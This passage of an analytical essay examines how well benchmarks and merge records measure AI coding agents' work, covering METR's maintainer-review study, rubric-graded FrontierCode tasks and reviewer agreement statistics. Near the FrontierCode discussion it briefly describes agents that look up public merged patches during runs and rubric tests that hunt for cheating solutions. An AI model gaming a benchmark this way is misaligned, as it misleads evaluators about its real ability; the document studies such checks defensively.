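The mix of submissions can also change over time. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) report that submissions rose sharply at first after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Human contributions then declined, while those from mostly rule-based bots stayed high. A project's merge rate could therefore change from one year to the next even if its standards stayed the same.

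Qi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a patch's content on merging from the effect of the repository that received it. They examined 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. The merge rate ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the repository had merged other AI pull requests in the past. It also rose with the agent's own record in the repository. Merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed than unmerged ones, but the researchers found no difference between the two groups in the type of fix, the description, the tests or the reported measurements.

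Qi and colleagues also ran some of the fixes. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, three improved less than claimed, and nine made no significant improvement or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected fixes, the claimed improvement held up in only six. Merged fixes seem to have been better on the whole, but the study selected and tested the two groups differently, so these figures give only a rough idea of the difference.

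### Patches closed for other reasons

Rejections are often as hard to interpret as merges. OpenStack sometimes abandoned patches because of release timing, and AI pull requests close for similarly external reasons. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected AI pull requests. Of these, 126 (36%) had a visible technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31%) closed because of workflow problems, such as being duplicates, being inactive, or being only tests of the process. The remaining 117 (33%) had no visible reason for rejection.

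The paper concludes that technical failures were not the main cause of rejection, but this depends on why the unexplained cases were rejected. Technical failures accounted for 53% of the 236 rejections with a visible reason.

Other studies give lower figures. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributed 22% of 600 rejections to the code, usually because it failed automated checks, and found no meaningful human involvement in 38%. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects merged 475 of 567 AI pull requests and 516 of 567 human ones. Technical shortcomings explained 4.4% of the AI rejections, or about four pull requests. The studies use different categories and samples, so they don't establish a single rate.

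Filtering the records helps, but it shrinks the sample and may bias it. An evaluator could compare patches only within the same repository and type of change, exclude self-merges and workflow closures, and require a human review. In Duma and colleagues' data, the human-review requirement alone would leave about 5,350 of the 33,596 AI pull requests. If projects reserve human review for changes they consider risky, the remaining patches would also be harder than average, and their merge rate would understate how often projects accept the agent's work.

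## METR's maintainers and the patches already merged

For its March 2026 study, METR paid four active maintainers to review patches for their own projects rather than relying on merge records. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing framework). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. They rejected about a third of the merged patches, so the study also tests the reviewers' reliability.

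### How the reviews worked

The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a model sees the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch has to pass both the tests that fail until the issue is fixed and the tests that check that the rest of the program still works.

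METR took existing attempts at 95 of these issues by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had one attempt per issue and no chance to respond to feedback. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 only as a side check, and in the main analysis it counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to an earlier state. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automated checks could not run on the old code, so the maintainers had to rely on being told that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also had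 to ignore missing tests, because the models had not been properly instructed to write any.

The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, although METR notes that they may have guessed from the style.

### The gap between tests and maintainers

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7. To allow for noise in the reviews, METR calculated these merge rates by dividing the share of the models' patches that the maintainers accepted by 68%, the acceptance rate for the human-written patches. Without this adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

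The underlying averages can be calculated from the two gaps, 34.9 and 24.2 points. Dividing the share accepted by 0.68 raises it by the difference between them, 10.7 points, so that share must be about 23%.

| Average of the five models | Share of all attempts | Share of attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Maintainers accepted | 23% | 40% |
| Accepted, after dividing by 68% | 34% | 58% |

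The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that passed the tests, or 42% after the adjustment. The study's headline figure of "roughly half" lies between the two. LeadDev reported that maintainers rejected between half and two thirds, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted rates.

Some rejections were about code quality, such as not following the project's conventions, and GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models. In other cases, the maintainer said that the patch did not resolve the issue or broke other code. Those rejections concern correctness, so the gap is not purely a matter of taste.

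A rejected patch may also need only a little more work. In METR (2025), staff estimated that patches that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. The tasks in that study were much larger, with human fixes changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The 8-minute figure seems to use unadjusted verdicts, under which even the human patches would succeed only 68% of the time. Both figures also depend on extrapolation, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

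### Why the trend is less certain

Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The estimate comes from a line fitted to five models, and the standard error does not account for the choice of models. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not state of the art on this benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

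The gap in points between test scores and merge rates can widen simply because more patches pass the tests, so even a well-established widening would not mean that newer models' passing patches are less mergeable. Combining the adjusted and unadjusted trends, as above, gives a rise of about 28 points a year in test scores and 18.5 in adjusted merge rates. If the maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches after adjustment, the merge rate would have risen by only about 16 points a year, and the gap would still have widened.

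*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts, argued that merge rates had not improved since early 2025. It fitted several statistical models to all but one of the merge rates, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for each rate. A constant rate had a lower average squared error (0.0100) than a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117) or a rising line (0.0129). The post concluded that language models had not become better at programming for more than a year.

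That is too strong a conclusion from five points. The line typically missed by about 11 percentage points and the constant by about 10, which is a small difference. This method also tends to favour simple models when there is so little data. The oldest model came out eight months before the next, so when it is left out, the line has to extrapolate a long way. The constant rate, which did best, also rules out the improvement in late 2024 that the post reports.

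Merge rates can also miss progress. The share of accepted patches barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

Entropic Thoughts acknowledged that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models. That still seems true, since METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, shows no follow-up as of mid-November 2026. The 24-point gap therefore describes models that are more than a year old. It may also reflect the older setup used to run them, which tended to produce lower scores than the developers reported.

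### Why maintainers rejected merged patches

METR calls the human-written patches that the projects had already merged "golden patches". It randomly selected 47 of them, about half of those for the 95 issues, and mixed them in with the AI patches. The maintainers accepted 32 (about 68%) and rejected 15. Yet they rated the average golden patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, and about 85% of the golden patches at least 80% of the way.

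METR takes this as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective. But not all the rejected patches came close to acceptance. If the 32 accepted patches all scored 100%, the other 15 must have averaged about 69% for the overall average to be 90%. About seven golden patches scored below 80%.

Reviewer noise could explain some of the rejections. The study can't show how many, because no maintainer reviewed the same patch twice.

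Differences in strictness or taste could have the same effect without any noise. In the earlier example, Ana accepts patches 1 and 2. If an evaluator later showed both to Ben, he would accept only patch 1, whether he was the stricter Ben or the one with different preferences. The baseline would be 50% in either case, even though each reviewer applied a consistent standard. Golden patches are especially prone to this because, by definition, somebody was willing to merge each one.

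The projects' standards may also have changed. The issues are old, and a maintainer applying today's standards might object to something that was normal when the project merged the patch.

Finally, the maintainers lacked context. OpenAI points out that merged code in open-source projects often comes out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A reviewer who sees only the finished patch may object to a compromise without knowing the reasons for it. The missing automated checks may also have made some maintainers more cautious.

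However, maintainers may have recognised some golden patches from their projects' history and accepted them for that reason. Without recognition, the baseline might have been even lower than 68%.

The study can't show how much each of these contributed. Noise, strictness and taste are about equally plausible explanations for the many patches that scored well but were rejected. The seven or so with low scores seem more likely to reflect changed standards, missing context or a serious disagreement with whoever merged the patch, although a reviewer could also have misunderstood the code.

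### What dividing by 68% assumes

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches and 68% of golden patches, METR reports an adjusted merge rate of 34 / 68 = 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject some good patches but never accept a bad one.

To see why, let *t* be the true share of mergeable patches, *s* the chance that a maintainer accepts a mergeable patch, and *f* the chance that they accept an unmergeable one. The share they accept is then

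*r* = *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*,

and solving for the true share gives

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If every golden patch is mergeable, *s* is 68%. The formula reduces to the division above when *f* is zero. But if maintainers accept 10% of unmergeable patches, the corrected figure is (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41%. Out of 100 patches, the maintainers would accept 28 of the 41 mergeable ones and 6 of the 59 unmergeable ones, or 34 in total.

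The correction should be smaller for this study. Patches that failed the tests count as rejections automatically, so maintainers could wrongly accept only patches that had passed. We should therefore apply the formula only to passing patches, 39.6% of which the maintainers accepted. With a 10% false acceptance rate, the mergeable share of passing patches is (39.6 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 51%, instead of 58%. The average gap between test scores and merge rates then grows from 24 points to about 28.

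We can't measure the false acceptance rate with golden patches, because none of them is known to be bad. An evaluator would have to add bad patches, such as ones with planted defects. The rate is unlikely to be zero. In the file-position experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, participants found only about half of the planted defects, although they were not maintainers reviewing their own projects.

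The explanation for the rejected golden patches also affects the result:

| Assumption about the maintainers' verdicts | Mergeable share of passing AI patches |
|---|---|
| They reject 32% of mergeable patches and never accept an unmergeable one | 58% |
| They reject 32% of mergeable patches and accept 10% of unmergeable ones | 51% |
| They are right by today's standards, which have changed since the merges | 40% |
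| They are wrong 32% of the time, whether or not the patch is mergeable | 21% |

The adjustment requires all the errors to go one way, but there is no obvious reason they would if the rejections are pure noise. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a maintainer is as likely to accept a bad patch as to reject a good one. If standards have changed and we want to know what the projects would accept now, the maintainers' rejections were correct and no adjustment is needed.

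Differences in strictness and missing context are harder to correct for. Dividing by 68% works only if these problems lead maintainers to reject the same share of acceptable AI patches as of golden patches. The acceptable patches that a strict maintainer rejects will mostly be borderline, so the adjustment is too small if a model's acceptable patches are borderline more often than the human ones. If maintainers rejected golden patches because they couldn't see the original discussion, the adjustment may be too large, since the models' patches did not come out of such a discussion.

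Directly comparing the two kinds of patch avoids the division. The AI figures below are averages derived from the study's unadjusted results.

| Maintainers' verdict | Golden patches | AI patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 68% | 40% |
| At least 80% of the way to mergeable | 85% | 59% |

The AI patches did worse by 28 points on acceptance and by 26 on the more lenient measure. Relaxing the standard helped both groups by nearly the same amount, so strictness about the last step doesn't explain the difference.

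METR stresses that this still isn't a fair comparison of AI and human developers. The human developers could usually revise the golden patches after feedback, before they were merged, while the AI patches were first attempts. Better prompting or a round of review might have fixed many of the AI patches.

### How precise the baseline is

A baseline from 47 patches is imprecise. Its standard error is the square root of 0.68 × 0.32 / 47, or 6.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 55% to 81%. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted rate from 42% to 62%.

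METR says its intervals leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The interval for the average gap runs from about 19 to 29 points. Moving the baseline between 55% and 81%, with everything else fixed, changes the gap from 16 points to 30. Including both sources of error would raise the standard error from 2.7 points to about 4.3 and widen the interval to roughly 16 to 33 points.

The gap would disappear only if the baseline were as low as 40%, the rate at which the maintainers accepted passing AI patches. Sampling error in the 47 patches is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole gap. But these calculations treat the patches as independent and leave out the uncertainty from sampling only four reviewers.

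### Good patches that fail the tests

The main analysis also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. For one issue (3.7%), the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

An OpenAI audit gives more reason for doubt. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. For example, the tests for one issue import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

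The audit concentrated on difficult tasks, so the rate is probably lower across the whole benchmark. But models fail most often on those tasks, so the study also assumed a rejection most often there.

A failing patch isn't necessarily mergeable just because the test is flawed, and maintainers rejected most of the patches that passed. If they had accepted 3.7% of the failing patches, the average gap would shrink from 24 points to about 22. If they had accepted 19%, it would shrink to about 12. The assumption that they would accept none could account for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

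OpenAI also found that three newer models could recall golden patches or issue details for some tasks, evidently because they had seen them in training. If the models in the maintainers' study had also memorised some of the fixes, their test scores and merge rates would both overstate how well they handle new issues. The effect on the gap between the two measures is unclear.

### One reviewer for each patch

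The study doesn't measure inter-rater agreement, and kappa can't be calculated from its data, because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, and METR randomly divided the scikit-learn patches between that project's two maintainers.

The patches were divided randomly between the two scikit-learn maintainers, so both should have received patches of similar quality. Comparing their acceptance rates could still show whether one was stricter than the other, but the study does not report those rates separately. Even equal rates would not rule out a difference in preferences.

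The original merge decisions are not a good substitute for a second reviewer, because the projects had accepted all 47 patches. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so they agreed with the original decisions 68% of the time. Chance agreement is also 68%, so kappa is zero however reliable the reviewers are. Measuring agreement with past decisions would also require patches that the projects had rejected.

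The maintainers received a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. These ratings were not independent judgments of the patches, and the bonus may have encouraged the maintainers to look harder for faults.

Each maintainer also saw several patches for the same issue at different times, so an earlier patch could have influenced the verdict on a later one. METR tested for this and found that the chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points with each round of reviews, with a standard error of 3.7. This isn't evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule out a shift of several points per round.

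The lack of shared patches matters most for comparisons between projects. The adjusted gap between test scores and merge rates was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The models may have been worse at following pytest's conventions, or its one reviewer may have been stricter than the others. A second pytest maintainer reviewing the same patches could have helped distinguish these explanations.

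## FrontierCode's rubrics written by project maintainers

METR had to pay a maintainer to read every patch, so evaluating another model the same way would take another round of reviews. For Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, launched in June 2026 and updated to version 2.0 in October, a maintainer writes a rubric once per task, in advance, and an automated system grades every patch against it.

According to Lu and colleagues, more than 20 maintainers built the 150 tasks in FrontierCode's first version from 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in total. But the rubrics can then grade patches without anyone reading them, including all 750 that a model produces in five attempts at every task.

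A fixed rubric also removes some reviewer noise, because a rushed maintainer can't hold one patch to a different standard from the rest. But the maintainer has to anticipate solutions that nobody has written yet, and a mistake in the rubric can affect every system's score.

### Blockers, weights and scores

The maintainer weights each criterion and decides whether it is a blocker. Blockers include correctness and sometimes limits on performance or scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style and readability, which would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0; otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

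Suppose Ben, who dislikes helper functions, writes this rubric for a bug fix:

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is gone | blocker | 40% |
| Nothing else breaks | blocker | 30% |
| The patch adds no helper function | non-blocker | 20% |
| Names follow the project's conventions | non-blocker | 10% |

A patch that meets every criterion except the third scores 80%. If Ben halved the weight of that criterion, the patch would score 89%, but if he made it a blocker, the score would be 0. The choice of blockers can therefore matter much more than the exact weights.

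The number of blockers also affects how many patches pass. If patches have a 90% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others, 48% will clear all seven blockers on a task with seven, and 35% will clear all ten on a task with ten. Tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) have 43% more blockers than before, about the same increase as from seven to ten.

Scores fell between version 1.1 and version 2.0, from 54.6% to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 44.2% to 17.7% for the open model Kimi K3. However, the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from stricter rubrics.

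Some criteria in version 2.0 concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. They cover requirements that the prompt leaves out but that an agent should be able to infer, such as fixing the same bug in a similar part of the code. This is realistic, since maintainers often expect contributors to notice such things. But the criteria depend on a judgment about what a careful developer would have inferred, and two maintainers may judge this differently.

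Opus 5.5 had the top score, 45.5%, when Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026. A passing patch can score at most 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have cleared every blocker. If the passing patches scored 85% on average, the pass rate would be about 54%, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches.

### What tests grade and what a language model grades

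The rubrics combine several methods of grading, and a language model has a part in some of them.

| What the rubric checks | How | Role of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Run the task's tests on the patched program | none |
| Correct behaviour in complex tasks | Adapt the tests to the patch, then run them | adapts the tests or the program |
| Damage to existing code, build errors and formatting | Run a command and see whether it succeeds | none |
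| The patch's own tests | Run them on the original code, where they should fail | none |
| Scope | Check which files changed and by how much | sometimes checks where or what kind of changes were made |
| Code quality | Compare the patch with a written criterion | gives the verdict |

Adapting the tests is meant to solve a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where a working fix could fail because it used a different function name from the tests. A language model can change the name in the tests to match the patch, but if it changes too much, it could hide a fault the tests should have caught. Lu and colleagues give no separate error rate for this step.

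The check on the patch's own tests is useful but easy to satisfy. A test that passes on the original code doesn't detect the problem. But if the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function will fail on the original code, because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test doesn't check anything the function does.

For code quality, the maintainer writes the criterion and a language model decides whether each patch meets it. The maintainer might have interpreted the criterion differently. Because a patch that fails even one blocker scores zero, small grading errors add up. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of good patches on each blocker, and these errors are independent, it will reject 13% of good patches when there are seven blockers and 18% when there are ten.

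### How Cognition tests a rubric

After drafting the rubric, the maintainer explains the reason for each criterion and then tests the rubric in two ways. First, the maintainer acts like a lazy or dishonest programmer and looks for an incorrect or incomplete solution that still passes. Cognition also asks its own coding agent, Devin, to find such solutions. Second, the maintainer writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one. The rubric is too rigid if that solution fails.

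This should catch some of the omissions that come from relying on one person's review. For example, a maintainer who forgot to require input checking may notice the gap when trying to cheat. But a maintainer who doesn't recognise a type of defect is unlikely to think of exploiting it, so having a second person try to cheat is valuable.

The maintainer also writes four solutions intended to receive different scores between 0 and 100%. If the deliberately mediocre solution scores as high as the best one, the rubric needs more criteria or different weights. This is a sensible check for quality criteria, which should rank patches by quality as well as separate correct ones from incorrect ones.

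However, the same person writes the rubric and the four solutions, and decides how good each solution is. Ben could write a solution with a helper function as his mediocre example and one with repeated lines as his best. His rubric would then reproduce his ranking, but Ana might still rank the two solutions the other way around.

An experienced contributor who leads a small group then reviews the work with the maintainer over several rounds of revision, and a Cognition researcher joins them for a final review. Researchers also attempt a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

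These reviewers can find unclear wording, missing cases and unreasonable demands. But they discuss an existing rubric with the person who wrote it, so their approval is weak evidence of what they would have written independently. They may also never have maintained the project.

### Two ways to print a warning

Lu and colleagues illustrate the grading with a task from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The task is to add a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for all of these warnings. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and always send the message to standard error, the channel that programs normally use for warnings and errors. C++ code can also write to that channel directly through std::cerr.

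Some warnings are several lines long. This simplified example, with a made-up message, shows the two ways of handling them:

```cpp
// Meets the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Keep a copy of the file.\n";

// Fails the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Keep a copy of the file.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version and failed a blocker, so its patches scored 0.

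One argument for the criterion is that the second version works only as long as LOG_WARNING writes to standard error. If the project later sends warnings to a file, the first line of the warning will go to the file and the second line will still appear on the screen. The purpose of the task was to handle all warnings in one place, and the second version handles part of a warning elsewhere. The instructions also said to use the function for every warning message, which arguably includes every line of the message. Many C++ programmers who have never seen jsonschema would probably prefer the first version for these reasons.

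But the instructions also said that warnings must always go to standard error, so a developer who assumes this is relying on the specification. The change that would cause trouble may never happen. If it does, someone will have to find and edit the remaining lines, which is only a nuisance. Another maintainer could reasonably merge the patch and clean it up later, or ask for the cleanup without considering it essential.

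Preferring the first version seems to be a sound maintenance rule, but making it a blocker is closer to one person's preference. We can't settle whether it should be a blocker by running the program, and would need to know whether other jsonschema maintainers would also refuse the patch.

Whether a criterion is a blocker can visibly affect the results. Diamond, the hardest subset of the first version, has 50 tasks, so each is worth up to two percentage points. Opus 4.8 led that subset in June with only 13.4%. If the LOG_WARNING task is in Diamond and the patches met the other blockers, making this criterion a non-blocker could have raised the score by nearly two points.

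### When the reference solution differs from the merged patch

Each task has a reference solution, which Cognition treats as a correct answer. In 80% of version 2.0 tasks, this solution differs from the patch the project originally merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its reviews often turned up subtle problems in the merged code. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability, which the company reported to the project's maintainers.

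This is a reason not to treat merged code as the ideal answer. METR similarly found that maintainers accepted only 68% of golden patches. The project probably merged the vulnerability because nobody noticed it, not because anyone judged it acceptable, which would make the original merge decision a mistake even by the project's own standard.

But a merged patch that differs from the reference solution might still pass. Cognition may have added a test, handled one more unusual input or changed the scope of the task. Tasks in the first version often came from a series of pull requests or an informal request, so there wasn't always a single patch that did exactly what the task asked. The rubrics are also supposed to accept valid alternatives.

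If the other 20% of merged patches pass because they match their reference solutions, anywhere from 0% to 80% of merged patches could fail. Grading the original patches with the same rubrics would determine the actual share. The rise from 60% to 80% doesn't show that projects are merging worse code, because Cognition checked the new tasks more rigorously and included more security work.

A rubric that took 40 hours to prepare may also set a higher standard than the project applies in daily work. Maintainers who spend half an hour on a pull request will miss problems they would object to after a week. The rubric would then describe what they want when they have time to examine everything, which is useful but does not predict whether they would merge the patch on an ordinary day.

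Because merged patches are public, an agent with internet access could also look up the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description of the benchmark by a research group that tracks AI progress, states that runs flagged for doing this receive a score of 0. That score penalizes how the agent found the solution and does not measure whether a maintainer would merge the patch.

### The claimed 81% improvement

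Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, which relies on tests. Elsewhere, they report 81% fewer "misclassification errors" than "other leading benchmarks".

An 81% drop in false positives is different from an 81% drop in misclassifications. A false positive is a wrong solution that the benchmark accepts, a false negative is a correct solution that it rejects, and misclassifications include both. Suppose the older benchmark accepts 100 wrong patches and rejects 100 correct ones. If the new benchmark accepts 19 wrong patches and still rejects 100 correct ones, false positives have fallen by 81% but misclassifications by only about 40%. For both to fall by 81%, false negatives would also have to fall by 81%. That may have happened, or one of the descriptions may be careless.

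The false-positive rate also depends on its denominator. For example, an easy benchmark might accept 500 of 1,000 patches, 50 of them wrongly, while a hard one accepts 100 of 1,000, 10 of them wrongly. False positives as a share of all patches would be 80% lower on the hard benchmark, but 10% of accepted patches would be wrong on both. FrontierCode is much harder than its predecessors, so the choice of denominator could account for a large part of the improvement.

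The post includes a chart of false positive and false negative rates by benchmark, based on records of agents' attempts. Its text doesn't specify how many attempts the researchers analysed or who decided which solutions were really correct.

The LOG_WARNING patch's score of 0 is a false negative if "correct" means that the program behaves as it should. If "correct" means that the patch meets the maintainer's standard, the score is right, but then the error rate depends on accepting the maintainer's choice of blockers. Under either definition, a low error rate would not show whether a second maintainer would have chosen the same blockers.

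### One rubric for each task

Lu and colleagues call rubric design "inherently subjective", but they don't report how much two maintainers agree when they write rubrics for the same task or apply the same rubric to the same patches. The version 2.0 announcement refers readers to their post for details of grading and quality control. Cognition does not seem to have published either measure of agreement.

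The closest evidence is the small study by Shi and colleagues, in which verdicts from different researchers using the same rubric agreed much more than verdicts from one researcher using two different rubrics. A shared rubric makes verdicts more consistent, but only by applying one author's answers to questions on which rubric authors differ.

Even rubrics that are mostly the same can lead to different verdicts. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose seven blockers for a task and have five in common. If patches have an independent 90% chance of clearing each blocker, 48% will pass each rubric, but the verdicts will differ on 18% of patches, and kappa will be 0.64. In practice, agreement could be higher or lower, because patches that fail one criterion may be more likely to fail others.

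Without a second set of rubrics, we also don't know which differences between AI systems depend on the rubric writers' choices. The 27.8-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 on version 2.0 would probably remain if other maintainers wrote the rubrics, but a small gap might not. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports 50.0% for its own coding model on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1, against 50.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. Each task is worth up to one percentage point, so reclassifying a single blocker could reverse their order.

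Differences in strictness between maintainers matter less when comparing systems, since every system is graded with the same rubrics. A maintainer's preference that happens to suit one system's habits is a bigger problem. Such preferences could average out over many maintainers, but the first version had only a little over 20 for its 150 tasks, or about seven tasks each, so one maintainer's unusual preference may affect several tasks.

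Outsiders raised questions about variance and reproducibility as soon as the benchmark came out, according to Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter whose writers were involved in the project. Cognition averages five attempts at each task, which reduces the effect of luck on a model's score. Averaging doesn't reduce uncertainty in the rubric, because all five attempts are graded with the same rubric. It also can't show whether a maintainer would choose the same blockers again a few months later.

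FrontierCode is hard for anyone outside Cognition to check. At launch, Cognition planned to keep the tasks private so that models could not train on them, although it offered to evaluate other companies' models. Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode scores from Cognition's leaderboard instead of running the benchmark itself.

Cognition also competes on its own benchmark, which gives it an interest in the choice of tasks and criteria. There is no sign that it used version 2.0 to favour its own model, SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth among the eight models it compared on both versions.

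## Whether one maintainer's taste can be measured

FrontierCode's rubrics largely record what one maintainer wants from each task. Some of that will be taste, which is worth measuring only if it lasts. Suppose a maintainer rejects a patch because it adds a helper function. The rejection is not evidence of taste if the maintainer would accept the same patch next month, or if every other maintainer would also reject it.

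This suggests that a maintainer's taste is measurable to the extent that their past verdicts predict their new ones better than colleagues' verdicts do.

### Comparing a maintainer with colleagues

The simplest way to apply the test is to have Ana and Ben both review the same patches twice, some weeks apart. Let *p* be the probability that Ana accepts a particular patch on a fresh reading, and *q* the probability that Ben does. Two verdicts from Ana differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two from Ben with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One verdict from each differs with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If we subtract the average of the first two probabilities from the third, we get

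*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)².

For example, if Ana accepts a particular patch 90% of the time and Ben accepts it 30% of the time, they disagree with each other 66% of the time and with themselves 30% of the time on average. The gap of 36 points is the square of 0.6, the difference between their acceptance rates. If they have the same probability of accepting every patch as each other, the gap is zero, however noisy they are. A gap therefore means their standards differ, in strictness or in taste, provided they don't remember their first verdicts.

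Evaluators usually want to know what Ben would think of patches he has never seen. They can build a predictor from his past verdicts and compare it with one built the same way from the same number of his colleagues' verdicts. Comparing it with a colleague who has read the new patch would be unfair, because the colleague may notice a defect that no record of past verdicts could reveal. Both predictors should also be given the rate at which Ben accepts patches. Otherwise, the one built from his verdicts could be more accurate only because it reflects how strict he is.

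Ben's consistency limits how accurately any predictor can match his verdicts. Suppose his repeated verdicts agree on 88% of patches. If he is equally likely to be inconsistent on any patch, each verdict differs from his usual one about 6% of the time, and a perfect predictor would be right 94% of the time. If he is instead always consistent on 76% of patches and decides at random on the other 24%, the limit is 88%. A predictor that is right 80% of the time is therefore about 14 percentage points below the limit in the first case and 8 in the second.

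### Teaching assistants who reviewed the same programs twice

Scott and Ghinea (2015), in *Reliability in the Assessment of Program Quality by Teaching Assistants*, ran a small version of the repeat test. Five teaching assistants, each with more than a year's experience, graded 12 programs by first-year students as pass, merit or distinction. They received little instruction. Two weeks later they graded the same programs again, in a new random order and with details such as variable names changed.

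Alpha was 0.841 between an assistant's two sets of grades, above the study's threshold of 0.667, but only 0.607 between different assistants. Agreement with a team of faculty was lower, at 0.522.

Disagreement was about 16% of the chance level when one assistant graded twice and 39% between two assistants. The two figures would have been the same if the assistants had shared one standard and applied it carelessly. Inconsistency within an assistant therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the disagreement between two assistants, and stable differences between them account for the other 60%. This split is approximate because the chance level may differ slightly between the two alphas.

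These differences could be in strictness, taste or both. An assistant who gives merits where another gives distinctions lowers alpha even if they rank the programs identically. Five people and 12 programs are also a small sample, and some assistants may have recognised programs despite the disguise.

The gap could well be smaller for maintainers of one project. They have often discussed what they want for the project, which should bring their verdicts closer together. They may also be less consistent with themselves, because they have to find subtle defects and may miss one that they caught in an earlier review. On the other hand, they have had years to form firm opinions about their code, which could make them more consistent.

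Nobody seems to have published the same test with professional reviewers making merge decisions. Le and colleagues asked some professional developers to reconsider their verdicts on correctness, but only those who had disagreed with the majority.

### Detecting a project's norms

Maintainers may also agree because they enforce the same conventions. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) found that about a third of code reviews contained feedback on following conventions. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a Lightning-AI reviewer who suggested replacing `IS_COLAB` with `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` to match the existing code. A reviewer from another project would have had little reason to object to `IS_COLAB`.

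Researchers can detect some of these norms from the code alone. They train a simple language model on a project's code to predict each token (a word or symbol) from the few before it, then measure how badly it predicts a new patch. A token that the model assigned a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit of surprise, and one assigned 1/8 contributes 3 bits. The average over all tokens is the patch's cross-entropy, which is low when the patch resembles the project's existing code.

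*Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) used this method and found that rejected contributions were significantly less similar to the project's code than accepted ones. Less similar contributions were also more likely to get a thorough review, and contributors' code became more similar to the project's as they gained experience. Lenarduzzi and colleagues found that violations of a general set of quality rules made no difference to acceptance. The two studies cover different projects, but together they suggest that maintainers care more about their own project's habits than about general rules.

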